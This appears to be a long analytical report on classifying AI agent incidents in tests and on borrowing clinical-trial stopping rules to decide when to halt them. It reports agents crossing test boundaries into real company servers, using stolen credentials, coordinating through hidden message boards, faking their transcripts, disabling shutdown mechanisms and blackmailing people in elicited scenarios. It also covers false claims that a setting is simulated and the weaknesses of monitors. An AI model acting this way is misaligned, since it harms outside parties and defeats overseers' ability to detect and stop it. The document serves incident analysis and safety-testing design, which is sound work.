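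The "related" criterion should be easy to meet. An event is related if a run probably produced it, even if the lab's own mistake made it possible. The lab can then send the fast report before anyone has classified the cause. An engineer's maintenance work that happens to appear in the network log is unrelated. Similarly, a patient in a drug trial may be hit by a bus, which is serious and unexpected but unrelated to the drug.

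### What the instructions and the boundary explain

An agent's instructions can explain much of its behavior. Anthropic re-ran Opus 4.7 from the point where it had found the real company. With the transcript unchanged, the model acted against the company's system in about 69% of re-runs. When Anthropic inserted a domain record showing that the business had existed for years, the rate was 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those re-runs the model only read data. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. The lack of an explicit prohibition therefore explains much of what Opus 4.7 did.

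Mythos 5 also stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of its scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. In July, Anthropic thought it likely that Claude would have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly said what was in scope. This drop is a reason to doubt that the same is true of Mythos 5, although a limit in the original prompt might have worked better than one added after the model had committed to its plan.

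Unclear instructions can also produce test artifacts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases of alarming behavior for which researchers found a benign explanation. In one, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. In another, Gemini 3 Pro was supposed to use only one tool but broke that rule when the tool was corrupted. It complied once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. Both explanations would rate at least "probable" on the adapted scale.

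The condition of the boundary also matters, because an agent that has to defeat a control to get out has good reason to think someone wanted it kept in. OpenAI's agents defeated a control, Anthropic's models used a gap, and AISI's agents had permission to be online. But a gap in the boundary can excuse only going through it, not stealing a password on the other side.

Testers should also check whether the agent could have stopped. Anthropic's internal research model lost its target because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. When Anthropic re-ran the model with permission to end the task if the environment had failed, it gave up every time within four steps of discovering the loss. When it got the same permission later, while already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps in only 40% of re-runs. The lack of an exit probably contributed to the incident.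 A lab can easily add a working exit, and an agent that goes out of bounds when it could have quit is much harder to excuse.

### Why stated belief is weak evidence

When an agent writes "this is a simulation", the lab can use that statement to excuse the agent's behavior. Anthropic accepted this excuse in July and withdrew it in September, after fresh copies of Mythos 5 classified most of the same evidence as real. Anthropic's other experiments show how unstable the agent's stated belief was.

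Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to publishing its package, roughly 15% about 180 actions later, and close to zero when it published, even though it had been collecting more evidence that the internet was real. The rate later jumped back to about 40%, right after the software condensed older parts of the transcript to save space. These swings are hard to explain if the model was weighing the evidence.

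The answers also depended on the audience. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Opus 4.7 was unreliable about permission. In 75% of samples it said it had authorisation, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

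Training may have encouraged models to assume they are in a simulation, since much of it takes place in simulated settings. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used the simulated setting to justify reckless or dishonest acts. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card and justified this by saying it was in "a sandbox anyway", which was true. A model with this habit might give the same justification on the real internet without having examined the evidence.

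This does not prove that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no sign in the model's reasoning that it knew it was being misleading. Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the tools gave some indication that the environment was real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

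Stated beliefs can still be useful as hypotheses to test. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into the internal research model's reasoning saying that its target was real, the model stopped in every re-run. It stopped in 14% of re-runs with a neutral sentence and in none with a sentence saying that everything was simulated. So belief does seem to have influenced that model, even though it had little effect on Mythos 5. The two transcripts contain similar statements about simulation, and the difference only became clear when Anthropic changed the belief and observed the model's behavior.

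### What the agent does when the facts change

An agent that stops when it recognises a real victim gives better evidence than one that only writes about recognising one, but a single stop can mislead. In re-runs from the point where the internal research model had originally backed off, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when a fictitious company name replaced the real one. Recognising a real company therefore made a difference, but usually wasn't enough to make the model stop.

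Anthropic could not determine whether the model's 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions is independent of its earlier decisions, which affects how reassuring that figure is. If it is independent, the chance that the model has stopped after n stretches is $1 - 0.945^n$. That passes 50% at n = 13, or 130 actions, which is slow but would eventually end most attacks. If the model instead tends to repeat its earlier decisions, it might continue indefinitely.

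Concealment is stronger evidence of misalignment, because an agent that has made an honest mistake has no reason to hide it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test for concealment in Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to commit a small change to a software project, but many old errors blocked the commit. In 13% of runs it used a forbidden workaround instead of fixing them, often after writing that the fixes would be a lot of work. The researchers then let it choose how broadly someone would review its work. A model trying to hide its cheating should choose a narrow review more often after cheating, and Kimi did not. They concluded that it was lazy but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also warned that the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood it, so the absence of concealment is weaker evidence than its presence.

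The last check is whether the behavior recurs after the lab repairs the fault, and whether it appears in other settings. Anthropic built simulated tasks in ordinary software and data work that agents could not finish without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross in 59% of runs, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. These results make it hard to blame Mythos 5's conduct on one partner's hacking exercises. But because the tasks were designed to be impossible within the boundaries, the percentages don't show how often the model would try this in normal work.

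Anthropic also recreated a simple version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat for high scores did so in 38% of runs. Training that rewards cheating is therefore a plausible cause of such attacks, though Anthropic's experiment can't show that it was the cause at OpenAI.

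### Two ways of recording incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and scores each on scales of overreach and deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence.

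Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behavior within the bounds of the task. Higher tiers cover agents that get around routine security or monitoring, and the top tier covers agents that resist an active investigation or attempts to shut them down. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

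Two scales are better than one because an agent can openly go far out of bounds, as Opus 4.7 did, or stay inside its task and lie about the result. Both scales mainly describe the model's conduct, so neither measures how much damage anyone suffered. The word "knowingly" also raises again the problem of determining what the agent believed. The tiers partly avoid this problem, because a tester can ask what kind of monitoring would have caught an action without deciding what the agent thought.

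METR's collection can't show how common such incidents are. Eighteen of the collected incidents come from METR's own capability tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones it considered most interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (its published safety reports on new models), so a lab that publishes more will appear more often. A Claude Opus 4.7 grader set the scores within each tier, even though seven of the incidents come from that model's system card.

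Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) label each of the 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry* as either realised harm, meaning a real party suffered a consequence, or demonstrated capability, meaning someone only showed that harm was possible. In 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database, which counts as realised harm. That year, researchers also showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The paper about the attack called it a real-world exploit, but Kumar and colleagues labelled it demonstrated capability because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

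The registry records the agent's causal role separately from the outcome. The agent may have acted itself, been the target, or produced output that a person then acted on. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This percentage mostly reflects how many incidents of each kind people happened to publish, so it doesn't measure the risk of using an agent. In the full registry, researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed flaws account for 285 records, five of which involved realised harm, while attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker account for 202, of which 179 did. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

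One of the five exceptions is relevant to escapes from tests. During a research demonstration, code controlled by the researchers ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. Kumar and colleagues classified the harm as realised, even though it happened in an experiment. By the same rule, Anthropic's break-ins count as realised harm, but the refused code in AISI's test does not.

### Blackmail that testers set out to produce

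Applying the three questions to the 2025 blackmail scenarios shows where people went wrong. Nobody was harmed, and the testers had built the situation on purpose. It was less clear what the results showed about the models, but many readers drew conclusions about the models' character directly from the blackmail rate.

Later experiments showed that the blackmail result depended heavily on the prompt. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed one instruction, which had told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues found that the sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had almost no effect on whether it blackmailed anyone, which casts doubt on the popular explanation that models were trying to survive.

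But 18% is still a high rate of blackmail, and an office assistant should not blackmail anyone with or without that instruction. The prompt can't explain the whole result. By the time Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted no blackmail in any tested scenario, the old percentages also no longer described current models.

If the lab had kept a list of expected behavior, it would have added blackmail of the fictional engineer before the first run. It would then have reported each threat as an ordinary test result, along with the scenario and the prompt, and declared no incident. If the model had found a way to email a real journalist, that behavior would not have been on the list.

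METR left tests designed to elicit misbehavior out of its 44 incidents, and it gave little weight to artificial demonstrations in its wider assessment of risk. That is right for a catalogue of incidents, but a lab would be mistaken to ignore elicited results altogether, because they can expose a weakness before it causes harm. Anthropic says its testing before release had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

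Anthropic's new simulations could easily produce the next exaggerated statistic. In the simulated exercise where Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the correct belief that at least part of the setting was fake. Some models even misbehave because they recognise a test. Lindner and colleagues, whose work is another of the ten cases in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, found that Gemini models sometimes noticed which bad action a test was designed to detect and chose it on purpose.

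### A decision table

A lab can combine the trigger list, the list of expected behavior and the causality grades in one table. The person classifying an event starts at the top and stops at the first row that fits.

| What the evidence shows | Class | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior is on the expected list, in the form listed | Ordinary result | Scores it as usual |
| The event meets a trigger for serious incidents | Serious incident | Starts the fixed response, then grades the cause |
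| The event meets all but one of a trigger's conditions | Near miss | Records which safeguard or piece of luck prevented the rest |
| No trigger applies, and a test fault is a certain or probable explanation | Test artifact | Repairs the fault and keeps the re-runs on file |
| No trigger applies, and a test fault is at most a possible explanation, or nobody has graded it | Safety-relevant incident | Investigates, and reclassifies only on the basis of re-runs |

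The last two rows apply only to behavior that would be dangerous or dishonest outside a test, so an agent that just wastes three hours doesn't need to be classified. The first row needs a limit, because otherwise a lab could excuse anything by listing it. Its entries should not cover real outside systems, except for named addresses such as an update server.

Suppose four events occur in the test with 2,000 runs.

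An agent looks through its own machine and opens a scoring file that contains the flag. The lab had left the file there by mistake. Scoring files are not on the expected list, but the agent changed nothing, so no trigger applies. The lab moves the file and re-runs the task 50 times. If no agent searches for scoring files, the event is a test artifact, although zero in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. If agents search for the file in eight of the 50 runs, the lab's mistake no longer explains the behavior, and the event is a safety-relevant incident. If the first agent had submitted the flag with a false account of how it broke in, it would have falsified the scoring, which is a serious incident under the fifth trigger.

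The network log shows that a test run sent traffic to an unlisted internet address. This meets the first trigger, so the lab treats the event as a serious incident and starts its fixed response. An hour later, staff find that a program had checked for updates before the agent issued its first command, and that a faulty firewall rule had let the traffic through. The lab, not the agent, caused the incident, but it remains serious because the same gap was open to every other run that day.

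**A login to a real company's server** meets the first two triggers, and probably the third if the agent used a password that the lab had not planted. The lab can respond before it knows what the agent believed. The open network is certainly a cause of the harm, but the lab initially rates it only "possible" as an explanation of the agent's conduct. The lab can then re-run the task from just before the login, making it clearer in some re-runs that the company is real and in others that access is forbidden, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. The event could score high on METR's overreach scale and zero on deception.

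If the lab's second copy of the logs shows commands that are missing from the agent's transcript, the event is serious under the fifth trigger, even if nobody outside the lab has been harmed. The cause may be innocent, such as a logging program that dropped lines when the disk was full, and re-runs can test for that. But the agent may also have falsified the transcript, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents in OpenAI's test had faked parts of their own records. Until the cause is known, the lab can't use the transcript to answer any other question about that run. A grade of "unassessable" must not lead to a milder class, because an agent that destroyed the evidence would then get the most lenient treatment.

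### Where careful readers would still differ

Two people could follow the table exactly and still disagree about what the behavior means. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions among its benign cases, because the model was too eager to complete the user's task. Anthropic regards the same kind of eagerness as recklessness, which it calls a form of misalignment. The post defines misalignment as knowingly violating the user's intent and a mistake as causing harm without realizing it. A model that partly recognizes a risk and continues fits neither definition well. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

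Kumar and colleagues give some idea of how much such disagreements can matter. They marked the agent's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. Among records in which the agent acted, 33% involved realised harm, but that share could range from 27% to 42% depending on how one settles the debatable cases. Their second reviewer could see the first one's labels, so the study did not measure how often two reviewers working independently would have agreed.

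Disagreement matters less when it is only about the cause. Both readers of the company login case would call it serious and start the same response, even if one blamed the prompt and the other blamed the model. In the case of the grader's file, the grade given to the explanation decides the incident's class, so the lab needs a threshold. It could count a fault as a probable explanation only if the behavior falls by at least 90% in 50 re-runs.

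Even that rule could be disputed. The banner that cut Opus 4.7's rate from 69% to 23% would fail it, while the operator's note that cut the rate to zero would pass. The note could be seen as only supplying a limit that a proper prompt would have contained, but a model arguably should not need a special instruction to stay out of a real company's database. The criteria therefore have to specify which repair the lab will test as well as how large the effect must be, and a lab can only do that in advance for faults it has thought of.

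## Deciding when a test must stop

A lab can take weeks to work out why an agent did something, but it has to decide within minutes whether to let the other runs continue. Doctors running clinical trials face a similar decision, though they have more time. If patients on a new drug seem to be dying more often, the difference may be due to chance or the drug may be killing them, and the doctors have to decide whether to stop the trial before they know which. Statisticians have developed stopping rules for this, which set in advance the conditions under which a trial pauses or ends.

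### Why early looks mislead

Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) reported on a survey of 40 cancer trials. In 33 of them, the investigators had analysed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

Each early look gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result, much as each extra analysis does. If researchers compare two equally good treatments after every fifth of the patients and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, the false-alarm rate is 14% instead of 5%, and with ten looks it is 19%. (The formula $1 - 0.95^k$ would give 23% for five looks, which is too high here because each look reuses the data from earlier ones.)

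*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) includes a simulated trial in which both treatments had a true success rate of 30%. When each group had 143 patients, one group had 16 more successes by chance (p = 0.042). At the planned end of the trial the difference was still 16, but the groups were much larger and p was 0.212. Anyone who had stopped the trial at the earlier look would have reported a treatment effect that did not exist.

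The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at every look, p < 0.0158 if there are five. Pocock applied it to a lymphoma trial in which tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The final p-value was between 0.0158 and 0.05, so he called the difference interesting but inconclusive.

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very strict early on and relaxes later. For five looks at the data, the p-value thresholds are roughly 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.008, 0.023 and 0.041. Researchers often prefer it because early results vary widely and the last threshold is close to the usual 0.05. It also increases the maximum sample size only slightly. In one set of simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding a single early look with this correction raised the maximum from 500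 per group to between 502 and 519.

Both boundaries assume that researchers know how many looks they will take. Alpha spending removes that restriction by treating the 5% error rate (alpha) as a budget. A function fixed in advance sets how much of the budget researchers may have used by the time a fraction t of the data is in. One that imitates O'Brien-Fleming is

$$\alpha(t) = 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(1.96/\sqrt{t}\right)\right],$$

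where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It releases about 0.001% after a fifth of the data, 0.6% after half and the full 5% at the end. If a meeting slips and the committee looks at 53% of the data instead of 50%, the function still gives a valid threshold.

### Who looks at the results

The people running a clinical trial usually should not see its interim results, because they may treat or recruit patients differently once they know which group is doing better. Many trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the committee as a group of experts who review the accumulating data and recommend that the company continue, change or stop the trial. The committee is often the only group that sees which patients got which treatment.

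The committee works under a written charter, ideally agreed before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out who sits on the committee, how members declare conflicts of interest, when they meet, what data they will see and what they may recommend. US rules require such a committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one when patients risk death or serious illness.

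Even when there is a committee, the company makes the final decision, and outsiders often can't check the rule it used. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* found that 24 of 68 clinical trials with planned early looks at the data did not disclose their stopping rules.

### A trial stopped for harm

In rich countries, doctors routinely give a child in shock a rapid infusion of fluid, called a bolus. Hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda mostly did not, and the FEAST trial tested whether they should. Children with severe fever and poor circulation received a bolus of saline, a bolus of albumin solution, or no bolus. *When enough is enough* (Todd, Heyderman and colleagues, 2013) describes what the monitoring committee saw each time it reviewed the data. The table combines the two bolus groups.

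| Committee meeting | Children | Died within 48 hours, bolus | Died within 48 hours, no bolus | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 406 | 9.5% | 13.5% | 0.22 |
| October 2009 | 844 | 10.3% | 11.1% | 0.71 |
| January 2010 | 1,337 | 10.8% | 9.6% | 0.50 |
| July 2010 | 2,196 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 0.06 |
| January 2011 | 2,987 | 10.2% | 7.0% | 0.004 |

Fluid boluses seemed to be saving children's lives when the committee first looked at the trial data, but by the last look, children who received one were 46% more likely to die. The committee had agreed to stop the trial for benefit if p fell below 0.002. It had discussed the danger of fluid overload but never set a threshold for harm, and it later agreed only that stopping for harm should require less evidence than stopping for benefit. In January 2011 p had not fallen below 0.002, but the committee voted unanimously to stop because the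 bolus had no prospect of proving better than ordinary local care.

The lack of a numerical harm threshold probably did not delay the decision much, since a threshold of 0.05 would not have stopped the trial in July 2010 either, when p was 0.06. Between the data for that meeting and the data for the next, 54 of 513 children given a bolus died, compared with 13 of 258 without one, but the committee could not have foreseen this in July. The lack of a threshold mattered more for trust, because when critics later asked whether the trial had stopped at the right time, the committee could point to its reasoning but not to a limit it had set beforehand. *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* (Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues, 2016) notes that protocols often leave stopping guidelines vague or omit them.

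The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 women, had a limit for breast cancer risk. According to *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, the trial ended in 2002 because the risk passed that limit and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. *State of the evidence 2017* gives the increase in breast cancer as 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 59%. Few committees would stop a trial for benefit when the confidence interval reaches zero.

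### Why harm needs less proof

If a committee wrongly stops a trial for benefit, doctors may give a useless drug to patients for years. If it wrongly stops a trial for harm, the world may lose a useful drug, but the patients in the trial are safe. The FDA therefore considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. The protocol for an aspirin trial, *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, gives "the primacy of patient safety" as the reason for the same choice.

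As an exception, the FDA accepts that a committee may want a more precise estimate of a side effect before giving up a treatment that seems to be working. Checking the data repeatedly can also produce false alarms about harm, just as it can about benefit, so the committee still needs a defined boundary for harm, even if it is a looser one.

The case for a loose boundary is stronger in agent testing than in drug trials. Ending a drug trial is almost irreversible because patients go home and recruitment stops, but a lab can freeze a run, save the state of its machines and often resume it an hour later. An escaped agent could also attack a company that gets no benefit from the test and, unlike trial patients, never agreed to take part.

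### One grave event is enough

The FDA separates adverse events that need a comparison between groups, such as heart attacks, which happen to older people anyway, from those that can point to the drug from a single case. The second kind includes a few rare reactions, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. An agent's login to a real company's server is similar. The lab doesn't need a comparison group to know that it should not have happened, so it should stop the test at the first one.

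If an event has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is $1 - (1-p)^n$. A test of 2,000 runs has a 63% chance of showing an event that occurs in one run in 2,000, so a model with that tendency would complete the test without showing it more than a third of the time. If the event occurs in one run in 10,000, the chance of seeing it in the same test is 18%.

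In the example test with 2,000 runs, the lab should stop every run the first time an agent contacts an outside machine, uses a real credential, messages a real person or tampers with the logs. If one run passes a note to another, the lab should stop every run on the same server, even if the note is harmless, because the other rules depend on runs not influencing each other. An agent logging in to the wrong machine inside the closed environment is less urgent, and the lab can pause that task while someone reads the transcript.

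A lab that stops testing at the first event should not calculate a rate from it. If the first event comes in run 40, dividing one by 40 gives 2.5%, which is 50 times the true rate if that rate is one in 2,000. If a lab always ran tests until the first event, its estimates would average 7.6 times that true rate. The lab can avoid this mistake by reporting the event with the number of runs and the stopping rule.

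### Counting lesser events

Stopping at the first event makes no sense for blocked attempts to reach the internet, since ordinary software causes some of them. Here the lab needs a count. Suppose it tolerates a rate of 1% and reviews the runs in daily batches of 200. It expects about two such events a day and has to choose a number that would be surprising. The chance of at least c events in a batch is

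$$P(X \ge c) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\binom{200}{k}p^k(1-p)^{200-k}.$$

With p = 0.01 and c = 6, a harmless batch has a 1.6% chance of stopping the test. But the lab checks repeatedly, as in a clinical trial, and over ten batches the chance of at least one false alarm is 15%. Each check uses separate runs, so the simple formula for independent tests applies. If the true rate is 3%, each batch has a 56% chance of stopping the test.

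| Stop at | False alarm in one batch (true rate 1%) | False alarm over ten batches | Caught in one batch (true rate 3%) | Caught within two batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 events | 5.2% | 41% | 72% | 92% |
| 6 events | 1.6% | 15% | 56% | 80% |
| 7 events | 0.4% | 4% | 39% | 63% |

A threshold of six events is reasonable if a false alarm means losing half a day and the events are only blocked attempts. If the firewall is new or the model is much more capable than the last one, five may be better. The lab can stop the test as soon as the count reaches the threshold. The count can only rise during the day, so stopping immediately gives the same false-alarm rate as checking at midnight.

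Larger batches make it easier to tell harmless rates from worrying ones. With five batches of 400 and a threshold of nine, the false-alarm risk over the whole test falls to about 10%, and a true rate of 3% triggers the rule in 85% of batches. But a gradual increase can go on for two days before the count reaches nine.

The tolerated rate matters more than either choice. If ordinary software causes blocked attempts in 2% of runs instead of 1%, the threshold of six will stop 21% of harmless batches, and the chance of at least one false alarm in ten batches will be 91%. Staff would soon want to abandon the rule, so the lab should first test the threshold on old transcripts, as it does with the trigger list.

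A rule that stops the test at six events in a day would also miss five events a day for ten days, even though they add up to 50 in 2,000 runs, or 2.5%. The lab can fix this by also stopping when the running total reaches 30. This adds only about a 2% risk of a false alarm if the true rate is 1%, and it would almost certainly catch a steady 2.5%.

Alternatively, the lab can look after every run. The mathematician Abraham Wald described a method for this in 1945, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that it served to check the quality of wartime production. In a one-sided version, the lab compares how well rates of 3% and 1% explain the k events seen in n runs, and stops when

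$$3^k\left(\frac{0.97}{0.99}\right)^{n-k} \ge 20.$$

That means stopping at four events within 50 runs, five within 100 or seven within 200. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of stopping is at most one in 20, however long the test lasts. But the number of events needed to stop rises with the number of runs, so after a long quiet period the method is slow to detect a model that starts misbehaving on, say, day eight. Daily batches detect this sooner because the count restarts each morning.

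### What a clean test can show

If no event occurs in n runs, the true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate p that would leave at least a 5% chance of a clean test satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives p ≈ 3/n. The lab can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5% after one clean day of 200 runs, and below 0.15% after 2,000 clean runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a lab needs 299 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence.

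The bound covers only events that the lab would have noticed. If its monitors miss half of these events, 2,000 apparently clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%. The bound also applies only to the conditions of that test. According to the red-team paper, a harm rate depends on the prompts, the scoring and the sampling as well as the model, so a clean result with one harness is weak evidence about another.

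For rare events, a single failure is more informative than a long clean record. The paper considers how well a test of 520 prompts can distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. When the given rate is below about 0.13%, a single harmful output is stronger evidence than none, and above that the reverse is true. Most labs would want the rate of real break-ins to be far below 0.13%, which is another reason to react to the first one.

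### When runs are not independent

This arithmetic assumes that runs are independent. OpenAI's were far from independent. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message, although each was supposed to work alone. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same credential for the software server, so what one agent learned could help the next. In such a test, the first event makes further events more likely. A lab that waits for a sixth event could find that hundreds of agents are already involved.

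One fault can also affect every run. If someone leaves a firewall port open, it is open in all 2,000 runs, and six events with that single cause may trigger the count rule. That would be a false alarm about the model, but a good reason to stop the test and close the port.

Shared tasks have a subtler effect. Suppose the 2,000 runs consist of 40 tasks with 50 attempts each, and attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation ρ, and the runs are worth roughly

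$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2{,}000}{1 + 49\rho}$$

independent ones. Even at ρ = 0.1 that is only about 340, and the bound after a clean test rises from 0.15% to about 0.9%. If every attempt at a task gives the same result, the lab really has 40 runs and a bound of roughly 7%. The danger is greatest with impossible tasks, which caused most of the trouble at OpenAI, because a few of them can account for nearly all the events.

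A lab can check for these effects while the test is running. If events are independent and occur in 1% of runs, for an average of two a day, the daily counts should mostly fall between zero and five. Counts of 0, 0, 0, 11, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 over ten days have the same average, but something obviously happened on the fourth day.

### OpenAI's pause rule

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 sets out a stopping rule for the company's own tests. Automated monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment immediately. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end a test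 automatically if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI was still writing the triggers in August. They are meant to cover attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and attempts to defeat another company's security controls. Each level of severity is to have a set response. In the plan, OpenAI also promises to specify who may pause a test, isolate systems and approve a restart.

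The most important part of the rule is its default when nobody is sure. On June 27, an alert had already led staff to the agents' message board, but they let the run continue. A more sensitive alarm would not have changed that decision. A rule to stop the run unless someone could show that the alert was false might have, because staff would have needed a reason to continue.

The default for unsettled alerts can affect how many real incidents continue. Suppose a hypothetical test produces 20 severe alerts, of which four are real, and staff can correctly settle half of the real alerts and half of the false ones within 30 minutes. If unsettled runs continue by default, two of the four real events continue. If unsettled runs pause, no real events continue, but the lab pauses eight runs needlessly. If the lab then makes its alarm more sensitive and detects a fifth real event, half the real events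 will still continue under the first default unless staff also get better at settling them.

OpenAI's rule still allows an hour's delay, with half an hour to notify someone and half an hour to assess the alert. Agents can do a lot in that time. On July 11, according to OpenAI's chronology, an agent obtained a Hugging Face server's internal configuration at 04:38, and live credentials were on the agents' message board by 05:04. For grave events, the lab should cut network access automatically and investigate afterwards. The rule's word "expected" is also weaker than "required". In addition, the people deciding whether an alert is false may be the ones whose experiment would stop.

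Stopping a test completely can be difficult. When OpenAI responded on July 20, its staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 software repositories they had used for messages. By July 23 the company believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on July 29 it found one more version still in use. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task. A lab should try out its stop procedure before the first run.

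A monitoring committee could not meet quickly enough to order the pause. The FDA makes a similar point about short trials, and suggests planned pauses or an independent monitor instead of a full committee. In a ten-day agent test, the person on duty could be allowed to stop the test, while only someone outside the test team could approve a restart. Outside approval would protect the restart decision, which is the easiest to rush because the team is by then behind schedule and wants its results.

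### Too many alarms

Staff may get so many false alarms that they stop taking them seriously. This is likely even with a good monitor if real violations are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of real boundary violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. If one run in 2,000 contains a real violation, the test will produce about 20 false alerts for each real one. At 200 runs a day, staff would get about two false alerts a day, which is manageable. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of harmless runs, they would get about 20 a day, and someone who has dismissed 150 in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully. At the scale of OpenAI's test, even a 1% rate would mean hundreds of false alerts.

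A lab can wake people only for the worst alerts, as OpenAI plans to do, and leave the rest in a queue for the next morning or add them to the daily count. It can also require two signals before it pages anyone, such as a suspicious transcript and an entry in the network log. If each signal wrongly flags 1% of runs and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same run only once in 10,000 runs. But requiring both also misses more real events. If each signal catches 95% of them, only about 90% will trigger both. The errors may also not be independent, particularly if both monitors read the agent's own account of what it is doing. An outside connection in the network log should therefore be enough to page someone without a second signal.

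False alarms are also more disruptive when they stop more of the test. No team would long accept a rule that pauses the entire test for every minor alert. If a minor alert pauses only the run that caused it, the other runs continue and even 200 alerts waste little computing time, though someone still has to read them.

Even with tiered alerts, tired staff may be tempted to dismiss an alert too quickly if doing so ends the pause. The lab can counter this by having someone outside the test team re-read a random sample of dismissed alerts each day. If the sample contains even one real event, the lab should re-read the rest of the dismissed alerts before starting the next batch. If the same harmless cause keeps triggering alerts, the team should fix it or add a narrow exception for it, because raising the threshold for every alert would also hide unrelated events.

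## Linking incident criteria to a lab's safety framework

Once a test has stopped, the lab has to decide how to respond, which may mean repeating a completed assessment, postponing the model's release or telling its board. Large labs already commit in advance to responses of this kind in their safety frameworks, the published policies that state what safeguards a model's capabilities or risks require. Of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. Eight include conditions for halting a model's development.

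Labs began writing safety frameworks voluntarily, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. A lab would therefore find it harder to drop incident criteria written into its framework than criteria kept in an internal memo.

### Three thresholds and who applies them

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Its most disputed threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It is also met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one, so if a normal year multiplies a model's effective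 scale by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

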